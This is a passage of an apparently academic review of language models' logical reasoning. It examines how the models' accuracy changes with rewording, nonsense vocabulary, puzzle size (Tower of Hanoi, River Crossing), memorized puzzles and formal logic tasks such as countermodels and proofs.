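For problems with up to 1,024 people, high reasoning effort almost eliminated the sensitivity to wording. The model was the same in every row, so the improvement came from the reasoning it wrote out before answering, about 2,000 tokens per original problem and 3,500 per reworded one. This supports the view that long reasoning is a general method rather than one that works only for a particular phrasing. However, the model may also have practiced on similar problems, since puzzles about things in a row are common and BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, includes a generated set of them.

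At 2,048 people, by contrast, the identities above give $R = 63\%$, $D = 4\%$ and $U = 33\%$ for high effort. Since accuracy was 94% in the original wording and 65% in the other, the model solved 31% of the problems only in the original wording and 2% only in the reworded version. Random variation would have produced changes in both directions, so something about the reworded problems must have caused the additional errors. The low-effort row shows again why invariance should be read alongside accuracy. Agreement rose to 82.5% while accuracy fell towards chance, which is roughly what would happen if the model gave nearly every question the same answer.

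At 2,048 people, the arrangement of the reworded statements changed along with the length of the line. In the shorter lines, the generator reworded an unbroken run of statements at one end. In the longest lines, it reworded each statement independently with a 50% chance, so the two phrasings were mixed throughout. Jiang and Zhai therefore do not attribute the drop to length alone. Placement matters, since GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 82.6% on the shorter lines when the reworded statements formed a run and 74.9% when they were scattered. The 99.4% score for high effort comes from the easier arrangement.

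Token limits also affected the results. With thinking on and a limit of 24,000 tokens, 100.0% of the answers Qwen3.5-27B finished were right on the original problems, and 99.6% on the reworded ones. When unfinished answers were counted as wrong, its accuracy fell to 87.0% and 79.1%. Rewording hardly affected the accuracy of finished answers, but it made the model hit the token limit more often.

### Nonsense words and shuffled premises

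Changing a problem's nouns and verbs affects accuracy much less than turning its statements round. Every LogicSkills sentence appears in English ("A human chased a donkey that chased it") and in Carroll's nonsense vocabulary ("A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it"). Rabern and colleagues found that ten models averaged 83.0% accuracy at picking out valid conclusions in English and 84.4% in nonsense words. OpenAI's o3 scored 99% in both, while GPT-4o scored 85% in English and 87% in nonsense. So o3's lead over GPT-4o does not depend on familiar words.

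Equal averages can hide changes on individual problems, as GPT-5-mini's did, but o3's could hide very few. If the two sets contained the same problems, at most 2% of o3's results could have differed between them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, which scored 73% in English and 80% in nonsense words, up to 47% could have differed.

The comparison is also less demanding than it looks. Facts about real donkeys don't help determine what follows from the English version, so switching to nonsense words removes little useful information. Invented words are also common in logic tests such as PrOntoQA, so a model's training may well have included them.

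Everyday content mattered more in older models. *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the same logical templates in bare symbols and in stories from 12 subject areas. Stronger models, up to GPT-4o, tended to do better with symbols, while smaller ones relied on the stories. The subject area also affected the scores.

Nonsense words cause trouble when the deduction depends on them. In Jiang and Zhai's line problems, Qwen3.5-27B without thinking did well on "more zorbic than", whose opposite, "less zorbic than", follows from ordinary grammar. For "vorpward of" and "morpward of", the prompt had to explain that the two words are opposites. This explanation was not enough for models that had to answer at once. Accuracy on the reworded problems was only 54.6%, and no model that Jiang and Zhai tested gave more stable answers than its bias towards "yes" or "no" would produce.

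In 2024, *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* rearranged the premises of deduction and school mathematics problems and found that the models of the time were sensitive to the order. The effect looks small for later models. Jiang and Zhai found that reshuffling alone changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points, even without reasoning.

That result has limits, because they compared one random order with another, rather than with the order in which a proof would use the premises. The shortcut also makes order less important. When order carries information, models use it. An early version of the generator listed the people's names in their order in the line, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% on those problems and 77.3% once the generator shuffled the list.

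*GSM-Symbolic*, also from 2024, made new versions of school mathematics problems and found that models' scores dropped. But some versions contained new numbers, which can change both the answer and the difficulty of the arithmetic. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model depended on the wording. Statements with a fixed truth value avoid that problem.

### Rewordings that change the meaning

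In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) took theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics verified by the proof checker Lean, and had GPT-4o reword each in up to eight ways. One rewording turns "$\sqrt{x} \ge 0$" into "$0 \le \sqrt{x}$", and another replaces "prime" with "has exactly two positive divisors". Nine models then judged each statement true or false. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ran in their default mode, while the others could write no more than 20 tokens.

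Thomas and Thomas looked at 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original form, to separate sensitivity to wording from ignorance. DeepSeek-V3 misjudged at least one rewording for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. These figures are much higher than the error rate per question because each theorem had about six rewordings and a single error was enough to count it. Haiku still got 86.0% of all items right, but it mostly repeated the same wrong answers when sampled eight times per item, so its errors were not random.

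The models also differed in which rewordings caused errors. Reversing a comparison made Claude Sonnet 4.6 fail 16.7% of the time but never made GPT-4o fail. GPT-4o did worse than Sonnet when a definition replaced a technical term.

On the first set of theorems, reasoning did not clearly make models more consistent across rewordings. Among the theorems each model knew, o4-mini got at least one rewording wrong for 10.0% and DeepSeek-R1 for 18.4%, while GPT-4o's rate of repeatable errors was 8.5%. With only about 50 theorems, the margins of error overlap too much to rank these models. On a second set of 100 harder theorems, the two reasoning models were the most consistent of the nine tested. This would be expected if long reasoning helps mainly where quick answers are unreliable.

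Some of the apparent failures came from errors in the test items. All nine models did badly when GPT-4o had rephrased a theorem's logical connective, for example by writing "exactly when" for "if and only if". Thomas and Thomas checked 15 of these rewordings and found that 7 were wrong. GPT-4o had turned theorems of the form "if A then B" into "A if and only if B", which adds a claim that may be false. Models that answered "false" were marked wrong even though they had judged the new statement correctly. Removing the 7 faulty items halved the failure rate, from 22.2% to about 11%.

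These items stood out because most models accepted the original theorem but rejected the rewording. The same check on MathCheck, a published benchmark, flagged faulty rewordings in 4 of 129 groups of problems. Without them, GPT-4o dropped from second to fourth among the four models compared, because it had agreed with the faulty answer key where other models had not. The check misses bad rewordings that happen to keep the right truth value, because they cause no disagreement. It could also flag a correct rewording that is too hard for most models, so a person still has to review what it flags.

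The sample problem that Jiang and Zhai print has a similar slip in the statement "Mark is behind Donna". The other six statements describe two shorter lines, which join into one only if Mark is in front of Donna, so the printed question has no definite answer. Few of the problems with up to 1,024 people can have this fault, because GPT-5.4 scored nearly perfectly on them. The 2,048-person block used a different rewording scheme and produced a one-sided drop, so it would be worth running the same check there.

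### "Does it not follow?"

Even a rewording that logicians accept as equivalent can mean something else to an ordinary reader. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In a typical item, they stated that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asked whether it is true that Savir might be there. In other versions, they asked whether this is false, whether it follows, or whether it does not follow.

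Averaged over all models, accuracy was 67.7% for "does it follow" and 29.2% for "does it not follow", far below the 50% that guessing would give. The other negated questions, such as "is it false that", scored between 48.8% and 58.4%. Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower on "does it not follow" than on those other negated questions. In a second comparison, which changed only the form of the negation, Sonnet scored 78.5% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 17.5% on the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid".

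Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, in every model that had the option. They name the settings for Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss, but not for the Claude models or GPT-5.4-mini. They also scored only the first word of each answer, so the study measures direct answers and cannot show how these models perform after long reasoning.

A model that had lost track of the logic would score about 50%, so a score far below that needs another explanation. One is that "Does it not follow that Savir might be there?" can be read as a rhetorical question, to which "yes" means that it does follow. A model that reads it this way gives the same answer to "does it follow" and "does it not follow". The answer key marks exactly one of the two as right, so the model's combined score on the pair should be 50%. Gemma 4 31B and Sonnet scored 50%, and Opus scored 51%. If the key accepted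 the rhetorical reading, Sonnet's score on the "not correct" and "not valid" questions would rise from 17.5% to 82.5%, close to its score on the unambiguous ones. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, and their results suggest that it explains most of the drop in the strongest models' scores.

Negation does not explain all of the study's results. Even without negated questions, only 10 of the 29 models did better than guessing both on items where "yes" was correct and on items where "no" was correct.

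Another pair of wordings tests a fallacy. If Savir will probably come and Ashwin will probably come, it does not follow that both probably will, since two independent events with a 60% chance each have only a 36% chance of happening together. Sonnet rejected the inference 96% of the time when it concerned two people at one party, but only 56% of the time when it concerned one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. Neither version is ambiguous. Attending and presenting tend to go together, which makes the conclusion more believable, but it still does not follow. Opus and Gemma 4 31B rejected both versions at least 99% of the time.

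### Misreading and misreasoning

Hasan and colleagues hold that a genuine reasoner would give the same answer however a problem is worded, because validity depends only on logical form and equivalent wordings share a form. On this view, a model whose answer changes with the wording must be relying on something other than logical form.

The weak point is working out a sentence's logical form, which a model has to do before it can deduce anything from the sentence. Jiang and Zhai draw on Stenning and van Lambalgen's work on human reasoning, which distinguishes reasoning *to* an interpretation from reasoning *from* one. A model that misreads a premise will give a wrong answer even if its deduction is flawless. The models that took "does it not follow" as a rhetorical question fit this description well.

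Misreading is a weaker excuse for errors on the line problems. GPT-4.1 got at least 98% of the reworded problems right with up to 16 people, so it clearly interprets "behind" correctly. Its errors appeared when it had to keep hundreds of such statements apart. Even if that can be called a reading problem, we would not credit a person with good deduction if they understood every premise of an argument but lost track of them when there were many.

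In another experiment by Jiang and Zhai, the models seem to fail at the deduction itself. Each problem gives rules in invented words, and the model must say whether a conclusion follows from them. One wording puts a rule's conditions first, after "if", and the other puts them last, after "whenever". With four rules, Qwen3.5-27B was right in both wordings on 95.5% of the problems. With 32 rules, all eight models tested, again answering without long reasoning, scored within four points of chance in the original wording. Over all problem sizes, average accuracy differed by less than two points between the two wordings. If one wording had been hard to read, the models should have done worse on it.

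The results that are hardest to explain as misreading come from a model that does reason at length. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced the rules in deduction problems with textbook equivalents. For example, "If Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the club" became "Carlos is not good at soccer, or he joins the club". They tested o3, which always reasons before it answers, and two models that come in versions with and without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers changed, about 20 points more than when the models answered the original problems again. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt made little difference. Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

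Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise logical equivalence, and they reject the idea that the rewritten problems are just harder. Their evidence is that o3's changes between two rewritten versions were nearly balanced, with 12.5% going from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. But two equally difficult versions would produce balanced changes even if difficulty had caused every error. They also measured random variation on the original problems, but a model may well contradict itself more often on problems it finds harder. English "or" can also mean "one or the other but not both", which is not equivalent to the original rule. The results show that o3's answers were much less stable than its near-perfect LogicSkills scores would suggest, but not whether it misread the rules or reasoned badly from them.

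When a model has to answer immediately, changing its answer after a problem is reworded is the weakest evidence that it cannot reason. GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to 79.2% of the line problems without reasoning and to 99.4% with high reasoning effort, with no retraining in between. Its inconsistency without reasoning is therefore not much evidence of what it can deduce when it can write out its steps.

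## Longer and harder problems of the same kind

A general method should keep working as problems grow, while a pattern learned from training problems may fail on sizes outside the training range. RoBERTa failed this way on RuleTaker after training on only the shortest problems. Making problems larger while keeping the rules fixed therefore looks like a good way to test whether a model has learned a general method or only such patterns.

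Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, that a model's accuracy should decline gradually as problems grow if it carries out a real algorithm, but collapse abruptly if it matches patterns.

One of their own puzzles shows the trouble with this prediction. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. If each move is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

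$$P(\text{no mistakes}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}.$$

| Disks | Moves | 1 mistake per 1,000 moves | 1 mistake per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | about 0% |

A solver that knows the right method and makes one mistake per thousand moves would succeed 88% of the time with seven disks and 2% of the time with twelve. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, which undercuts their prediction. We should expect a sudden collapse from a slightly unreliable general reasoner whenever the solution length grows exponentially. To tell the explanations apart, we need to know where the errors start and what kind they are.

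### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known study of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row must swap places, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones. Adding pieces makes each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a simulator checks every move.

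Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They sampled 25 answers at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but all the models scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

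As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more before answering. Near the point of collapse, however, they began to write less, even though most were far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a fundamental limit on how far reasoning effort can scale with difficulty.

Putting the solution algorithm into the prompt did not help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping either. The number of moves a puzzle required was also a poor predictor of whether the models could solve it. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

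The chance of a mistake on each move must have risen with the number of disks, even though the rule for choosing a move stayed the same. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, which implies a mistake rate of roughly 2% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but it almost always did.

### Impossible crossings and long answers

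In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three. The original experiments included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them in a revised version. Their main finding still holds, because most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable.

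Lawsen's other objection is that the longer solutions don't fit within the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before 13 disks, and argues that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, repeated the experiment and saw something similar. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through it. This explains the falling effort more simply than a fundamental limit does, but it doesn't explain the failures with seven and eight disks.

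Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length cannot be the whole explanation.

Their River Crossing results were very different. When they used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easy once the solver sees that one pair can ferry the other 99 across, one pair at a time, in 197 trips, keeping every actor with their agent. The small puzzles have no such routine and leave very few safe moves. The number of pieces is therefore a bad measure of difficulty, so a model can fail on a small puzzle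 and solve a huge one without any change in its ability.

Shojaee and colleagues also considered whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the errors. They ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable next token. It still collapsed, and in the Tower of Hanoi it did so slightly earlier than with random sampling. This rules out randomness as the main cause, but small errors could still accumulate, since the most probable move can also be wrong.

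*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how much of the difficulty of long problems comes from errors accumulating. Its system used separate model calls for each move of a 20-disk puzzle, discarded suspicious responses, and accepted a move only once it led a vote by a large enough margin. The system completed over a million moves without an error, so the models can evidently choose a single move correctly. But people designed the division into steps and the voting, so the result doesn't show that a model could organise such a long task on its own.

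### Carrying out a method and finding one

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen concludes that the models understand the solution and fail only at listing tens of thousands of moves. Their success is weak evidence of understanding, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models have surely seen the program many times. Shojaee and colleagues make this point to defend not allowing code.

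Arkoudas and Batzoglou object more generally that when a solution grows exponentially, failure is unsurprising and reveals little, because it is hard to separate poor reasoning from limits on output. The Tower of Hanoi also repeats one fixed pattern, so it mostly tests bookkeeping. The first point seems weaker than the second, since the collapse came at 100 to 200 moves, well within the limits. But bookkeeping is relevant to deduction, because a long proof also requires keeping track of what one has already established.

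People also make more mistakes on longer tasks. Chan admits to being almost certainly unable to write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without an error, and would write a program instead, but that doesn't mean Chan cannot reason. However, a patient person with pencil and paper could probably manage the 255 moves for eight disks by drawing the pegs after every move, and Claude had enough tokens to do the equivalent. Measuring people's error rates on the same written task would make the comparison more useful.

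Chan's best evidence for the Apple team's side is that models did much better at River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt used a familiar name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of describing actors and agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the correct solution even though their written reasoning had failed to find it, probably because they had memorized it. A training-distribution effect explains these results better than general reasoning does. Accumulated errors could explain the shape of an accuracy curve, but they don't easily explain these results.

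Utsho and colleagues tested newer models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, all from late 2025. They again found high accuracy on small puzzles and abrupt drops on larger ones, often of more than 50%. Any model that makes occasional mistakes must fail at some size, so it matters more whether that size changes as models improve than whether they fail at all.

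### Long lists of rules and deep formulas

Deduction problems can become harder without needing exponentially long answers. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models a starting fact, a goal and a list of rules such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and asked for the next step of the proof. Several rules apply to the starting fact, but only one leads to the goal. The difficulty depends on the number of these branches and on the "lookahead", the number of levels a systematic search must explore to identify the right one.

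An older benchmark, NLGraph, presents the same kind of problem as finding a path through a network. On its hard set, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96% and o3-mini 99%, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 79% and GPT-4o 75%. But the average lookahead there is below 2. Rameshkumar and colleagues built networks with lookaheads of up to 800, and every model's accuracy eventually fell to zero or close to it. The reasoning models' accuracy fell later than the others', at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200. On the proof problems it fell sharply much earlier, at around 16 to 32. It then settled near one half with two branches and one quarter with four, the levels expected from guessing.

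R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, so those limits do not explain the collapse. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 of R1's attempts in which it wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a connection that was in the list. After that, it usually reasoned correctly, but along the wrong branch. On networks without branches, all the models were nearly perfect when the connections were listed in path order, but failed on large networks when they were not.

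Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cannot go beyond the complexity of their training examples. They had no access to the training data of R1 or o3, so they estimated typical complexity from public collections of networks and proofs. R1's errors suggest a different cause, because it could follow a path but could not reliably find the right entry in a long list, much like the models that lost track of long lines of people. Training on longer lists might well help, but even a reasoner with a perfectly general method could make such errors when searching a text.

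Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, scaled up a task from propositional logic. The model sees a formula and must choose which of four assignments of "true" and "false" to its basic statements makes the whole formula true. Each extra level of nesting can double the formula's length. These are the scores with eight basic statements, where guessing would give 25%:

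| Levels of nesting | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 68% | 97% |
| 8 | 80% | 78% | 45% | 28% |
| 12 | 43% | 38% | 35% | 38% |

Claude trailed o1 by 1 point at four levels, 52 points at eight and 5 points at twelve. This is the same pattern as in Apple's puzzles, on a task that is plainly formal logic. The size of reasoning models' advantage on a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how hard its problems are. All three explanations allow for this pattern. A more reliable reasoner would lead most at medium sizes, and so would a model that had practised on medium-sized formulas.

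Another of their tasks shows how a formatting problem can look like an effect of difficulty. R1 had to pick the negation of a formula from four options. When the names were single letters, it scored 15% at four levels of nesting and 82% at twelve. Longer formulas are unlikely to be easier to negate, and 15% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the low score probably came from how R1 gave its answers or how the program read them.

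### Puzzles that only look hard

Malek and colleagues also made problems easier by changing a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. One original has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some mathematics. In the altered version there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon.

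| Model | Original puzzles | Altered, easy puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |

Every model did worse on the easy versions. The main reason seems to be memorization of the original puzzles, since 22 of o1's 97 answers were wrong and almost exactly reproduced the original solution. Malek and colleagues also retold 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting, for example with football fans instead of chameleons. All the models improved, with o3 rising from 75% to 80% and GPT-4o from 33% to 52%.

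These results show that familiar puzzles inflate scores, including those of reasoning models, but not that familiarity accounts for the reasoning models' lead. If it did, the lead should shrink when the memorized solution stops working, but o3's lead over GPT-4o grew from 12 points on the original puzzles to 55 on the altered versions. On the retold puzzles, o3 led GPT-4o by 28 points and o1 led it by only 7, so the result is less clear for o1.

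*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a second study of altered puzzles, supports the same conclusion. On its 149 items, o3 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o scored 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. The gap was much smaller between Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking (54.4%) and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.3%).

### Harder problems and a wider spread

By 2026, the strongest models could solve almost every problem in some older logic tests. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 200 ZebraLogic puzzles sampled for a comparison in *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark from Fudan University and Tencent. HyperLogic starts from 228 seed questions that undergraduates wrote in Chinese. AI agents rewrote these into 195 harder "Base" items, each with several sub-questions, and then into 100 "Hard" items. *HyperLogic* tested seven models, each at its highest reasoning setting.

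| Model | Seeds | Base, whole items | Base, sub-questions | Hard | Hard, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8% | 77.6% | 92.6% | 13.7% | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5% | 74.2% | 88.9% | 15.6% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6% | 57.9% | 81.6% | 4.0% | 41.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.0% | 52.5% | 82.9% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9% | 51.8% | 81.2% | 9.3% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3% | 45.6% | 67.2% | 3.0% | 20.7% |
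| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 85.8% | 44.6% | 73.2% | 5.0% | 26.0% |

The fall from 83.9–89.8% on the seeds to 44.6–77.6% on the Base items overstates the change, because a seed has one question, while a Base item has 4.7 on average and counts as correct only if every answer is right. When each sub-question is scored separately, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than on the seeds, and the other five models did worse by 3 to 20 points.

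However, models that score about the same on easy problems can differ a lot on harder ones. Their scores lay within 6 points of each other on the seeds and within 25 on the Base sub-questions. The required layout explains little of this wider spread, because another model judged the answers by their meaning. Output limits explain more. GLM-5.3 ran out of its 131,000 tokens without a readable answer in 99 of 585 runs, and excluding those runs raises its accuracy on whole items from 45.6% to about 55%. The two leaders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also had an advantage because they wrote the formal translations that logic solvers used to compute the answer key. A human expert checked the translations, but any reading of an ambiguous sentence that the two models shared would still favour them. Because all seven models are reasoning models, the spread cannot show what reasoning training added.

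Longer reasoning was not reliably more accurate. GLM-5.3 wrote a median of 52,700 tokens per Base item, more than twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol (22,300) or Claude Opus 5 (16,100). On the hardest third of the items, Opus 5 wrote 73,400 tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong, a pattern similar to the falling effort on Apple's puzzles. GLM-5.3 wrote more when it was wrong, and it often checked and rewrote answers it had already completed.

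Every model's most common errors were missing valid cases or including invalid ones. The Hard items are designed to make these errors more likely by having more possible cases than a model can list in its reasoning, and no model got more than 16% of them right unaided. Letting the models write and run code raised their scores by 17 to 40 points. This is better evidence than Lawsen's 15-disk program that a model can find a method it cannot carry out in its own reasoning. No textbook contains a program for these problems, so the model must first turn some 8,700 characters of Chinese prose into exact constraints. However, part of the gain may come from models seeing their mistakes when they run the code and trying again.

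## Other tasks within formal logic

Someone who understands what makes an argument valid can recognize valid arguments, translate sentences into logical notation, refute invalid arguments, write proofs, and find mistakes in other people's proofs. If reasoning models had only practised one kind of logic question, their lead should be large on that kind and small on other tasks that require the same understanding.

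A validity question tests little of this. One item in LogicSkills has five premises: everything is a tove, a borogove or a rath; Zindle or Bungo will whiffle; only toves will whiffle; and two more about raths and borogoves. The model must pick which of six statements have to be true. The answer, that a tove will whiffle, follows from the second and third premises. A model can find it from those two alone, without translating anything into symbols or working out why the other five statements do not follow.

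### Translation, countermodels and validity

Rabern and colleagues built a generator for LogicSkills with an inventory of more than 100,000 sentences, each paired with a formula. The formulas are in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", restricted to two variables and no identity sign. Under these restrictions, a program can determine whether any argument is valid. The generator draws three to five premises that can be true together, uses the automated solver Z3 to find a conclusion that follows, and adds five conclusions that do not follow but mention the same things. The main test has 600 validity questions, 600 sentences to translate and 300 arguments to refute.

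In one translation item the sentence is "Not all raths will whiffle and no toves chortled at Bungo". The prompt supplies the symbols: $O$ for "is a rath", $F$ for "will whiffle", $M$ for "is a tove", $P$ for "chortled at" and $c$ for Bungo. A correct answer is

$$\neg\forall x\,(Ox \to Fx) \;\land\; \neg\exists x\,(Mx \land Pxc).$$

In the countermodel task, the model receives an invalid argument in symbols and must refute it with a situation that contains only the objects 0, 1 and 2. One argument has seven premises. According to these, everything is exactly one of $M$, $N$ and $O$, each of the three has a member, no $M$ stands in the relation $P$ to an $M$, and $c$ stands in $P$ to itself. The remaining conditions involve two more names and two more relations. The conclusion is that $c$ is an $M$. This situation refutes it:

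$$M=\{0\},\; N=\{1\},\; O=\{2\},\; a=b=0,\; c=1,\; P=\{(1,1)\},\; Q=\varnothing,\; R=\{(2,0)\}$$

The premises contradict the conclusion, since an $M$ that stood in relation $P$ to itself would break the rule about $M$s. Any situation that makes all seven premises true is therefore a countermodel, and the only difficulty is finding one. A random assignment succeeds once in 2,048 tries, whereas a random choice among six statements is right once in six.

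The table gives the scores on the English items. The countermodel items are in symbols only.

| Model | Validity | Translation | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 85% | 89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 76% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 79% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% | 69% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 72% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 80% | 80% | 15% |
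| DeepSeek Chat | 76% | 81% | 35% |
| Phi-4 | 73% | 57% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 14% | 0% |

With the nonsense-word items included, GPT-4o scored 86.3% on validity and 10.0% on countermodels. The reasoning model o3 scored 98.8% on validity and 98.7% on countermodels, and translated 95.3% of the sentences correctly. Its lead is largest on countermodels, the task that looks least like a standard logic question. Practice on validity questions alone would not produce this pattern, so the results point to a broad gain.

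The gain depends on the task, however. Qwen3-32B, the other reasoning model, beat the best ordinary model by 47 points on countermodels but by only 4 on translation. This would make sense if reasoning training mainly improves search. Building a countermodel involves trying an assignment, checking the premises and revising, which a long chain of thought allows, while translation depends more on reading the sentence correctly. Ordinary models came close to Qwen3-32B on translation even though the prompt allowed only the formula as output, which prevented them from writing out their work.

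The models show a mild form of the same weakness in their validity answers. Of the 980 wrong answers from all ten models, 58.4% included the right conclusion but added at least one that does not follow. A countermodel rules out such a conclusion. Without these extra choices, average accuracy on validity would have been about 93% instead of 84%.

Results from two reasoning models, both from 2025, are not enough to show where the gain came from. It may come from training on similar problems, since developers can easily generate countermodel problems and logic-grid puzzles already give practice in satisfying many conditions at once. Rabern and colleagues did not run either model with its reasoning switched off, so o3's lead over GPT-4o may reflect differences other than reasoning. They also class Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash as conventional models without saying whether the models'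 reasoning modes were on. If Gemini was reasoning when it scored 13%, the case for a broad gain is much weaker than the table suggests. Gains on one task also need not carry over to others, since the small Llama model that Rabern and colleagues trained on translation and countermodels got no better at validity.

### Writing, checking and completing proofs

Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested a wider set of skills on 24 models. ProofGrid, which first appeared in 2025 and which they have since extended, has 15 tasks. Most of them use the proof language NDL, in which a typical line states a conclusion, a rule, and the statements to which the rule applies. For example, `B BY mp on premise-1, A` derives $B$ by modus ponens from the first premise and $A$. Suppose the premises are $A \to B$, $\neg A \to C$ and $C \to D$, and the goal is $B \lor D$. In ordinary notation, an NDL proof runs as follows:

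1. $A \lor \neg A$ (excluded middle: every statement is either true or false).
2. Assume $A$. The first premise gives $B$, and therefore $B \lor D$.
3. Assume $\neg A$. The second premise gives $C$, the third gives $D$, and therefore $B \lor D$.
4. $B \lor D$ (since it follows in both cases).

ProofGrid has four kinds of task: writing such a proof, checking a finished one, restoring hidden parts, and filling in missing steps. When parts are hidden, the line quoted above might become `MASK2 BY MASK3 on premise-1, MASK4`. The assumption of the second case may be hidden too, and the model must then use the first line and the form of the rule for cases to work out that it is $\neg A$. The test hides between 30% and 90% of the eligible parts of each proof.

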